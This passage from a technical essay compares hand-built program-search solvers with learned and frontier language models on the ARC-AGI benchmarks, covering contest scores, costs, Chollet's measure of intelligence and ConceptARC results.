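The case against enumeration also depends on how strong the LLM is. In Hinnerichs and colleagues' experiment, a systematic search guided by a cheap LLM's guesses found programs that fit the examples for about three times as many puzzles as the guesses alone did. Running the same search with a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether enumeration still helps when the guesses are good.

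## How program search and learned models compare on ARC-AGI

The systems that won the ARC contests of 2024 and 2025 used transduction, predicting output grids directly instead of writing programs. They beat every program-search system in those contests, but a fair comparison must also account for each system's training data, the puzzles it faced and the compute it used.

### Training on the puzzle itself

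A transductive network usually treats a grid as text and writes it cell by cell, so small error rates compound. If a network gets each cell right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets an entire 20-by-20 grid right less than 2% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it succeeds 67% of the time.

Test-time training made this approach competitive. It adjusts the network's weights on each puzzle before the network answers:

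1. The solver makes practice puzzles from the training pairs. It hides the output of one pair, treats that pair's input as the test input and keeps the other pairs as examples.
2. It makes many versions of each practice puzzle by rotating or mirroring all the grids in the same way and by swapping colours consistently.
3. It trains the network briefly on these versions, for which it knows the answers.
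4. The network predicts the real test output from several altered views of the puzzle. The solver reverses the alterations and picks the grid that comes out most often or with the highest probability.
5. The solver restores the original weights and moves on to the next puzzle.

The toy puzzle has two training pairs, so there are two ways to hide one. Combined with eight orientations and 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine colours, this gives 5.8 million practice puzzles. The network learns from them what this kind of puzzle looks like, but they add no new evidence about the rule because they all come from the same two pairs.

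*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports how much two techniques improved the score of a network trained on ARC-like puzzles, measured on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Voting over altered views of each puzzle multiplied the score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. The system scored 55.5%, the highest in the 2024 contest, but its developers didn't publish it in time to be eligible for a prize.

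The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. Their system also searches, but through grids instead of programs. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), the search extends each partly written grid in every way that keeps its total probability above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, at most ten complete grids can remain, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The system then ranks these grids by their probability under several rotated and mirrored views. If it multiplies the probabilities, a grid with 30% in each of two views (9%) ranks above one with 50% in the first and 2% in the second (1%).

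NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, followed the same design and won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The team trained a network of four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, on 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies. Some samples were synthetic puzzles, and others came from older collections such as RE-ARC, for which Hodel wrote a program for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle to generate new examples of it. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, using a new model that fills in hidden cells over repeated passes.

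### Small networks trained from scratch

Unlike NVARC, which started from a pretrained language model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is trained from random weights and has only seven million parameters. It stores a guess at the output grid and a separate block of numbers as working memory. A two-layer network updates the memory several times, uses it to revise the guess, and repeats this cycle. Reusing the same two layers gives the model many steps of computation without more parameters. TRM solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2's, and won first prize for papers in 2025.

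Mithil Vakde matched this with a small transformer, the standard network design behind language models. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents appear to cover the whole run, which would be less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The same model solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

Both networks train on the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' training pairs. Each puzzle has a learned code that indicates which rule the network should apply. Training does not use the hidden test outputs, so this is legitimate, but the networks need more training before they can attempt a new puzzle.

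CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving and has about 76,000 parameters. Its network learns to turn a short, noisy code into the grids that the puzzle shows. Training minimizes the length of the code plus the length of the corrections needed to reproduce those grids, much like the description lengths that Ferré used for programs. This score excludes the missing test output, but the network still generates a grid for it, and the pattern that best compresses the other grids sometimes produces the correct answer.

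### Frontier reasoning models

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write a long chain of thought and then the output grid. They often state a rule in that chain, but the rule isn't executed as code, so they count as direct prediction in this comparison. A preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and Berman puts the cost at about $200 per puzzle.

These models have since become much better and cheaper on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. In September 2025, *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) listed GPT-5 at 9.9% for $0.73 per puzzle and Grok-4 at 16.0% for $2.17. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% for $2.20, according to ARC Prize. In 2026, ARC Prize measured 42.4% for $0.45 with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on the contest's hardware. Its score fell to 22.8% at a low reasoning setting, so the result depends heavily on how much reasoning the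 model does.

### The same model with and without programs

We can learn little about programs by comparing Wind's solver with Grok-4, because the two differ in almost every other way too. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a much better-controlled experiment in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They started with more than a hundred puzzles that people had written as Python programs, and had an LLM mix and vary these to make up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles. They then trained two copies of the same language model on the same puzzles, one to write a program for the rule and the other to output the grid directly.

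Programs and direct prediction each solved about two fifths of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but they solved different ones. Programs did better on puzzles that required exact computation or combined several ideas, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier perceptual puzzles. For example, a program can count 17 cells and draw a bar of that length as easily as it can count three, while a network may draw the bar one cell too short. But a rule such as "clean up the damaged picture" is hard to program because the programmer has to define damage, whereas a network can learn what undamaged patterns look like.

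Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a program if one reproduced the training pairs and direct prediction if none did, which solved 56.75%. This works because a program can be checked against the training pairs, though one that passes may still be wrong. In its review of the 2024 contest, ARC Prize likewise observed that the two approaches tend to solve different puzzles.

Later experiments with stronger models also support the value of writing and revising programs, but they are less controlled. Eric Pang's system used Grok-4 to evolve programs and kept a growing library of useful ones, an idea that *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) traces to DreamCoder. It scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 per puzzle. Grok-4 alone scored ten points lower at a little over half the price. Imbue also evolved programs, raising the open model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% and Gemini 3 Flash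 from 34.0% to 61.4%.

In both cases the solver also had more attempts and could learn from its errors, so running code was not the only change. Berman's system, which evolved English instructions with the same Grok-4, scored 29.4%, slightly more than Pang's programs did. This suggests that the repeated attempts and revisions mattered at least as much as the code.

Nguyen and Trinh tested three open models on the contest's computer, with the same time limit and semi-private puzzles. NVARC's grid model averaged 33.06% after further training and better scheduling. Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.03% by reasoning at length and then writing a program to check against the training pairs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model with a tool for checking programs, reached 56.67%. A program that passed the check gave a second answer that was usually right, which is especially useful when a solver has two guesses.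 But the three models differ in size and training, so the ranking doesn't measure how much the programs alone contributed.

### Scores across the families

Rows in the table below can be compared, with some caution, only if they have the same letter, which means they used the same puzzles under roughly similar rules. A and B are public sets, C is the semi-private set without the contest's limits, D is the same set on the contest's computer, and E is the private set on that computer. A dash means there is no cost figure for that run.

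| Tested on | Family | System | Score | Date | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Unguided DSL search | Wind's solver | 40% | 2020 | – |
| A | Guided DSL search | GridCoder | 8% | 2024 | – |
| A | LLM-written code | SOAR | 52% | 2025 | – |
| A | Direct prediction | CompressARC | 20% | 2025 | – |
| A | Direct prediction | TRM | 45% | 2025 | – |
| A | Direct prediction | Vakde's transformer | 44% | 2026 | $0.002 |
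| A | Code and direct prediction | Li and colleagues' combination | 57% | 2024 | – |
| B: ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | Guided DSL search | AlexNot | 13.3% | 2026 | $0.000035 |
| B | LLM-written code | Imbue, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | February 2026 | $8.71 |
| B | Direct prediction | TRM | 7.8% | 2025 | – |
| C: ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Unguided DSL search | Wind's solver | 1.6% | May 2025 | – |
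| C | Direct prediction | The ARChitects' 2024 system | 2.5% | May 2025 | – |
| C | Direct prediction (reasoning) | Grok-4 | 16.0% | September 2025 | $2.17 |
| C | LLM-written code | Pang's system, with Grok-4 | 26.0% | September 2025 | $3.97 |
| C | Direct prediction (reasoning) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | late 2025 | $2.20 |
| C | Direct prediction (reasoning) | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | 2026 | $0.45 |
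| D: ARC-AGI-2, semi-private, contest limits | Direct prediction | NVARC's model, trained further | 33.1% | 2026 | at most $0.42 |
| D | Reasoning with checked programs | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.7% | 2026 | at most $0.42 |
| D | LLM-written code | Frieder's agents | 87.2% | 2026 | at most $0.42 |
| E: ARC-AGI-2, private, contest limits | Direct prediction | NVARC | 24.0% | 2025 | $0.20 |
| E | Not established | Fields Model | 91.25% | December 2026 | at most $0.42 |

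The $0.42 comes from ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which gives the contest's limit as $50 for 120 puzzles.

Even solvers in rows with the same letter differ in how much their design or training drew on the puzzles. Wind used some of the group A puzzles to design his language, while TRM and Vakde's network trained on the training pairs of all 400. With that caveat, the oldest DSL search in the table scores close to the small networks. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, AlexNot solves 16 and TRM about nine. A gap that small could be chance, but hand-built search can clearly compete with a network trained from scratch.

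The systems far ahead of it all use large pretrained models, but their scores also differ enormously. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of experiments that ended at 1.67% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's agents, which also write Python, scored about fifty times as high on the same set. One can therefore infer little about a system's score from the fact that it writes code without also knowing which LLM writes the code and how the system uses the results.

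The combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's official 2025 score, but AlexNot probably contributed much less than that. In Nguyen and Trinh's repeated runs, NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set, and runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If the combined score comes from that set too, AlexNot added about 2.6 points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

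### The 2026 results

ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private set, equivalent to about 110 of its 120 puzzles. NVARC's winning score a year earlier was equivalent to 29 puzzles. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second and that four teams passed 85%, the grand prize target given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

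Neither Faisal's report nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Fields Model produces its answers. Faisal credits the year's results in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe a DSL search, LLM-written code, direct prediction or a mixture. The highest score on the benchmark is therefore not yet evidence for or against any of these approaches. The contest's rules require prizewinners to publish their solutions, so Chen's code should show which ones the system uses.

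Another model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It has about a fiftieth as many parameters as NVARC's model, whose best run in Nguyen and Trinh's tests scored slightly lower (34.86%). So a network can solve a third of this benchmark without a large language model's knowledge, although TRM and Vakde's transformer did poorly on it.

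On ARC-AGI-3, Fields Model came second, behind Tufa Labs' 72.56%. Commercial models, which don't have to run offline, scored as follows in ARC Prize's tests:

| Model | Standard software | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard software carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

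According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did this partly by describing each game's mechanics as logical rules and developing a shorthand, which ARC Prize calls a domain-specific language, for tracking the game and planning moves. This is close to what Chollet wanted from a solver in 2019, except that the model created its own language while playing.

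### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of program search can object that learned models may have been trained on the public ARC puzzles or on imitations of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual colours for the digits in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. The ARC Prize foundation warns that such knowledge can raise scores even on hidden puzzles, if these resemble the public ones closely enough.

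Fields Model's 91.25% can't come from memorized answers, because only offline contest entries are tested on the private set, so no company can have trained on it. But familiarity with the general style of ARC probably does help, and designers of hand-built languages also learn from public puzzles, as Wind did. The ARChitects' winning system and o3 both scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 at first, and learned models recovered only after the new public puzzles had come out. The recovery could reflect better reasoning, more practice or both. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and scores from its first days, before anyone can train on it, would help to separate the two explanations.

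A related objection is that people also supply knowledge when they generate hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. Generating a thousand hole-filling puzzles builds in the assumption that holes matter, just as writing a hole-filling primitive does. This is a good reason not to say NVARC learned everything by itself, especially since some of its training data came from Hodel's hand-written generators. The reply is that primitives limit what a program can express, whereas examples only make some answers more likely.

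Generating many such puzzles also does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 rules in a hand-designed language and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. They kept a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a set of test grids, and required each puzzle's examples to rule out the most similar competing rules. Training NVARC's model further on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Training it on those puzzles and all the synthetic ones gave 28.61%.

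The synthetic puzzles may have looked too different from ARC puzzles. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and their typical input was twice as large. A language with thousands of distinct, well-checked rules can therefore still produce puzzles that are harder to learn from than the ones people write.

The systems differ even more in the computing power they use. NVARC costs $0.20 per puzzle, about 5,700 times as much as AlexNot. A system that Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle, some 860,000 times AlexNot's cost. These figures exclude the cost of training the models. Someone who cares about performance per dollar can reasonably rank AlexNot above many systems with higher scores.

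Program search might not catch up even with the same budget, because thousands of times as much computing takes an exhaustive search only a step or two deeper. AlexNot's evolutionary search might make better use of the extra computing, and running it for the contest's full twelve hours would be a simple test. Unequal budgets also don't explain the progress between the 2025 and 2026 contests, because the winners of both ran offline under the same limits on hardware and time. However, the models that entrants could start from had improved, and other people had paid to train them.

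The last complaint is that scores depend on the software around a model, as the ARC-AGI-3 table shows. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard software made GPT-5.6 Sol discard its reasoning between moves. When the software kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

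ARC Prize replies that it needs common software to compare providers on equal terms. Both positions make sense, since the standard score compares models under the same conditions and the adapter score measures what a model can do when it keeps its memory. Keeping memory also made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to test. Its 99.9% score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its 62.7% score without retained memory.

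Software matters just as much on the grid puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.81% to 44.03% on the contest computer, and Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model. They limited its thinking time, started a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, and added the program check. People designed that procedure by hand, so the learned model isn't solely responsible for that part of the score. A difference of 20 or 30 points can easily reverse the ranking of two LLMs. It is too small to explain the gap between AlexNot's 13% and the scores near 90%, but those higher scores come from learned models and hand-written software together.

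## Whether solving puzzles this way counts as flexible reasoning

A solver could satisfy the first three premises and still solve only one kind of puzzle. To count as flexible, it should at least handle tasks its designer did not foresee. If it can use a concept such as "inside" in one puzzle, it should also solve puzzles that use the concept differently. It should also work in more than one domain, since few people would call someone a flexible thinker just for being good with coloured grids.

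Chollet sorts systems by how far they generalize. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position doesn't generalize at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. An image classifier that recognizes new photographs of cats shows local generalization. Broad generalization, which Chollet also calls flexibility, means handling a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

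### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalization was. Each task contributes roughly skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience). In symbols:

```
I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

P  = [ H(S) − H(S | system) ] / H(S)
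E  = Σ [ H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data) ] / H(S)
GD = H(S | F, system) / H(S)
```

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is the value of reaching it. C is one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The first sum covers only the courses that lead to a solution, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score. S is the shortest program that solves the task, and F is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | F) is the number of additional bits needed to write S given F.

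P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. E, the experience, is the total relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the untrained system nor the shortest program that fits the training data supplies.

Including the original system in GD makes the measure "developer-aware". Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. In effect, Chollet treats the developer as part of the system, so the system gets no credit for knowledge that a person wrote into it.

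Suppose the right program for a puzzle takes 200 bits to write. Solver A has a DSL made for such puzzles and needs only 20 more bits, so its prior knowledge (P) is 0.9. Solver B starts with more general knowledge and needs 100 more bits, so its P is 0.5. Both get the missing bits from the examples, so experience (E) is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and P + E is 1 for both. The shortest program that fits the examples may still be wrong. If A needs 4 bits to correct it and B needs 20, generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.02 for A and 0.1 for B. Both solvers produce the same grid, but B's score is five times as high because its GD is five times as high and P + E is the same. If A's designer had included a primitive that solves the whole puzzle, A's score would be almost zero.

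A pretrained LLM also starts with a great deal of knowledge. Chollet's formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, which includes what an LLM knows about sorting, symmetry and ARC itself but not what it knows about Shakespeare. The relevant knowledge goes into the denominator whether one treats pretraining as priors or as experience. Chollet warned that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or unlimited training data. DSL designers use priors, while AI companies mostly use training data.

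Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet considered it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A DSL solver and an LLM start with different knowledge, so the formula can't be used to rank them.

The formula also doesn't account for Knoop's objection to brute force, because it measures information but not computing time. It would penalise Wind's solver for its 142 transformations but not for testing a million programs per puzzle. Chollet suggested that others could add terms for computation, time or energy.

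### Who did the abstracting?

The main objection to DSL solvers is that the designer has already done the hard part, which is abstraction. For example, the designer notices that several puzzles involve falling objects and writes one operation that covers them all. Chaining that operation with others takes much less insight. Chollet describes an early case, a 1960s program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. He argues that when developers can study such a test in advance, they can solve the problems in abstract form themselves and write the solution into the program.

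Wind took a similar view of his own winning entry. Ferré quotes him: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) quotes a member of the second-place team, who wrote that none of the 914 teams had found a "satisfying, AI-focused solution". Weights & Biases complained in its review that the contest had produced a lot of engineering to build in priors and search quickly, which defeated the purpose of testing generalization.

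Defenders can reply that having built-in primitives doesn't disqualify a system, because people have built-in knowledge too. Nobody expects a child to discover the idea of an object while solving a puzzle. Chollet recommended building core knowledge into general AI systems, and argued that people learn quickly because of their priors, since learning anything from data requires assumptions about it.

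But people had core knowledge long before anyone drew an ARC puzzle. The comparison is fair only if a designer fixes the primitives before seeing the tasks, and designers usually don't. ARC Prize says the concepts in such a language "frequently occur in ARC tasks", which a designer can know only by looking at ARC tasks. In *Iteration 10 solve arc tasks*, the competitor ironbar (2025) planned a new language by revisiting functions that had already solved 285 training puzzles and modifying them where needed. Wind also studied some of the public evaluation puzzles while developing his language.

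Hodel's language does better on this test. He designed it from the training puzzles alone, yet it can express the rules of most evaluation puzzles. This is weaker evidence about a solver, because a strong LLM was needed to write the programs.

Complete solvers, such as Ferré's first system and VIMRL, have usually done much worse on puzzles their designers hadn't studied. The evaluation puzzles are harder, but people's scores fell far less on them. So the objection is right about much of these systems' success, but not all of it, because a solver that combines two familiar operations to solve a hidden puzzle has found a combination its designer never wrote down.

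### One concept in many forms

Getting one counting puzzle right doesn't show that a solver can count in general, because it may have found some other property that happens to give the right answer. Moskvichev and colleagues therefore created ConceptARC, which has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts and three test inputs per puzzle. For the concept "same", one puzzle requires keeping the objects with matching shapes, another requires keeping the lines that run in the same direction, and a third requires comparing the two halves of a grid.

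They tested 415 people, the two top programs from the 2020 contest and OpenAI's GPT-4, with three guesses per test input. Both programs were older than the puzzles, so their designers could not have prepared for them. The table gives five of the concepts and the average for all 16:

| Concept | People | Wind's solver | Second-placed program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
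| Filled and not filled | 96% | 73% | 43% | 17% |
| Count | 88% | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Average of all 16 | 91% | 51% | 28% | 19% |

Wind's solver did far better than it had in the contest, largely because Moskvichev and colleagues made these puzzles easier. It was also well ahead of GPT-4 in 2023. But its scores ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the concept, while people's stayed between 83% and 97%. One would expect such uneven scores from a fixed set of operations that suits some concepts better than others.

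The mistakes differed too. In one copying puzzle, a person put the copy in the right place but deleted the original, while Wind's solver produced a grid with no sign of copying. The human averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 67 of the original 482 participants for careless or empty answers.

Odouard and Mitchell had tried a smaller version of this test in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022). They picked puzzles that the second-placed program had solved, such as one whose answer is the colour of the topmost stripe, and wrote variations on the same concepts. The program solved 29% of the variations on "top and bottom" and 8% of those on "boundary". If it had captured these concepts, it should have scored far above the 19% it achieved in the contest. Some decline from the original puzzles was likely anyway, because puzzles chosen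 from a program's successes will include some lucky guesses.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

By 2025 the best language models matched people on ConceptARC. Mitchell's group then tested whether the models had found the rules that the puzzle-makers intended (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The researchers had three models write down their rule along with each output grid, and judged each rule by hand. The models could run Python in the tests reported here. On the first attempt, OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the test inputs right and people got 73%. An unintended or wrong rule accompanied about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% of those from people.

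In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every training pair, but the numbering of the colours is arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong test output.

The comparison somewhat favours people, who saw coloured pictures and so couldn't be distracted by the digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Such shortcuts are not unique to neural networks, since some of Hodel's hand-written solvers calculated one colour by doubling another. Still, the results show that a correct grid is imperfect evidence that a solver has the intended concept, whether the solver is a DSL program or an LLM.

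Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* (2026) tested whether newer models can use a rule in several ways. Given an ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs obeyed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. The five models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

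Passing five tests is harder than passing one for anyone, and the study has no human scores on the five tests. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. A more informative result comes from cases where a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same training puzzle. Its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from applying the rule it had written.

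Program search has an advantage here because a solver that has found the right program can run it to judge a new pair or invent one, and can often repair a faulty pair by recalculating the output. It needs another search only to work backwards from an output to an input. An LLM could do the same if it kept its program, but each test in PotARCin started a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again.

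The same advantage matters when a puzzle has many test inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 puzzles for the 16 concepts, with ten test inputs each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%, whereas a correct program would solve all ten. It did best on "center" (83%) and worst on "count" (33%). They tested only open models, so the best commercial ones may be more consistent.

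VARC, a small network trained on the puzzles' own examples, solved all ten test inputs for 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, a higher share than any of the language models achieved. By Chollet's measure, the extra examples count against VARC, because ARC is meant to test what a solver can do with very few.

These puzzles came from a hand-built language in which layouts set out the scene, selectors choose objects, and actions change them. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the creation of varied puzzles about a concept without a system that understood the concept in a general way. The new generator has no such understanding. People again did the abstracting, by specifying which layouts, selectors and actions may be combined for each concept. An independent annotator recognised the intended concept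 in 97% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal representations of the puzzles. In the middle layers, two puzzles with the same action were closer together than two with different actions in 73% of comparisons (chance is 50%). For puzzles with the same concept, the figure was 64%. So the model appears to have learned categories that resemble a designer's primitives, such as recolouring and moving, but nobody has shown that it uses them to produce its answers.

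### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against hand-built knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. In his account, this helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use growing computing power eventually perform far better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

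ARC's history fits this pattern fairly well. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) wrote that the best algorithms still relied on complex hand-crafted rules, but learned models won the contest later that year and now score far higher than hand-crafted systems.

However, Sutton named search, along with learning, as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation. ironbar's *Solution Summary* similarly calls search and learning the only two ways to adapt to something new, and counts o3 as a system that searches through programs in natural language. On this reading, the mistake in the original proposal was its fixed, human-written vocabulary, although exhaustive search also gains little from more computation.

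Of the known advantages of hand-built languages, low cost is the strongest answer to Sutton, because AlexNot's tiny price per puzzle depends on having a small language that is quick to search. The solvers also need little or no training data, but only because the designer supplied the missing knowledge, which counts against them under Chollet's measure. Readability and exact checking are advantages of programs in general, including the Python that coding agents write.

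The lesson is also about the long run, so a company with one well-defined job, a tight budget and users who can correct mistakes may still do best with a hand-built language, as Microsoft did with FlashFill. That is a good argument for using such a language in a product, but it gives little support to the idea that the language is a route to flexible reasoning.

### Moving to another domain

A DSL solver's search procedure, merging of equivalent programs, check against examples and preference for short programs don't depend on grids, so they can be reused in a new domain. The primitives, the definition of an object, the rules for undoing each operation and any hand-written hints about what to try first are specific to grids. Someone has to rewrite them for the new domain and then find out what is missing.

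Few researchers have published how much work it takes to move such a system to a new domain, but the available cases suggest that it takes a lot. Das and colleagues had to write new patterns even for the short move from ARC to another set of visual analogies. DreamCoder used the same learning method across domains, but its developers gave it different starting primitives. AlexNot's method needed a new space of programs to search before it could find differential equations.

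ARC-AGI-3 shows the problem within the ARC family itself. Wind's transformations only turn one complete grid into another, so he would have to add ways to choose an action, remember what happened and guess a game's goal before his language could be used to play at all. Language models played the games without anyone writing such a language for them, and GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand as it played.

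Learned models also do worse on unfamiliar material. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, its score without Python fell from 77% to 6%, although the rules were the same. Berman wrote in 2025 that LLMs struggle to reason about things they weren't trained on but were improving fast. However, a company can train one model for many domains at once, whereas someone has to write a new DSL for each domain.

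LLMs could reduce that effort by writing the languages. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues already had AI help with theirs. If a model could write a language for any new domain without human help, the combined system would be much more flexible than one with a fixed DSL. But the language would no longer be hand-built, and the model would be doing the abstraction that the original proposal left to people.
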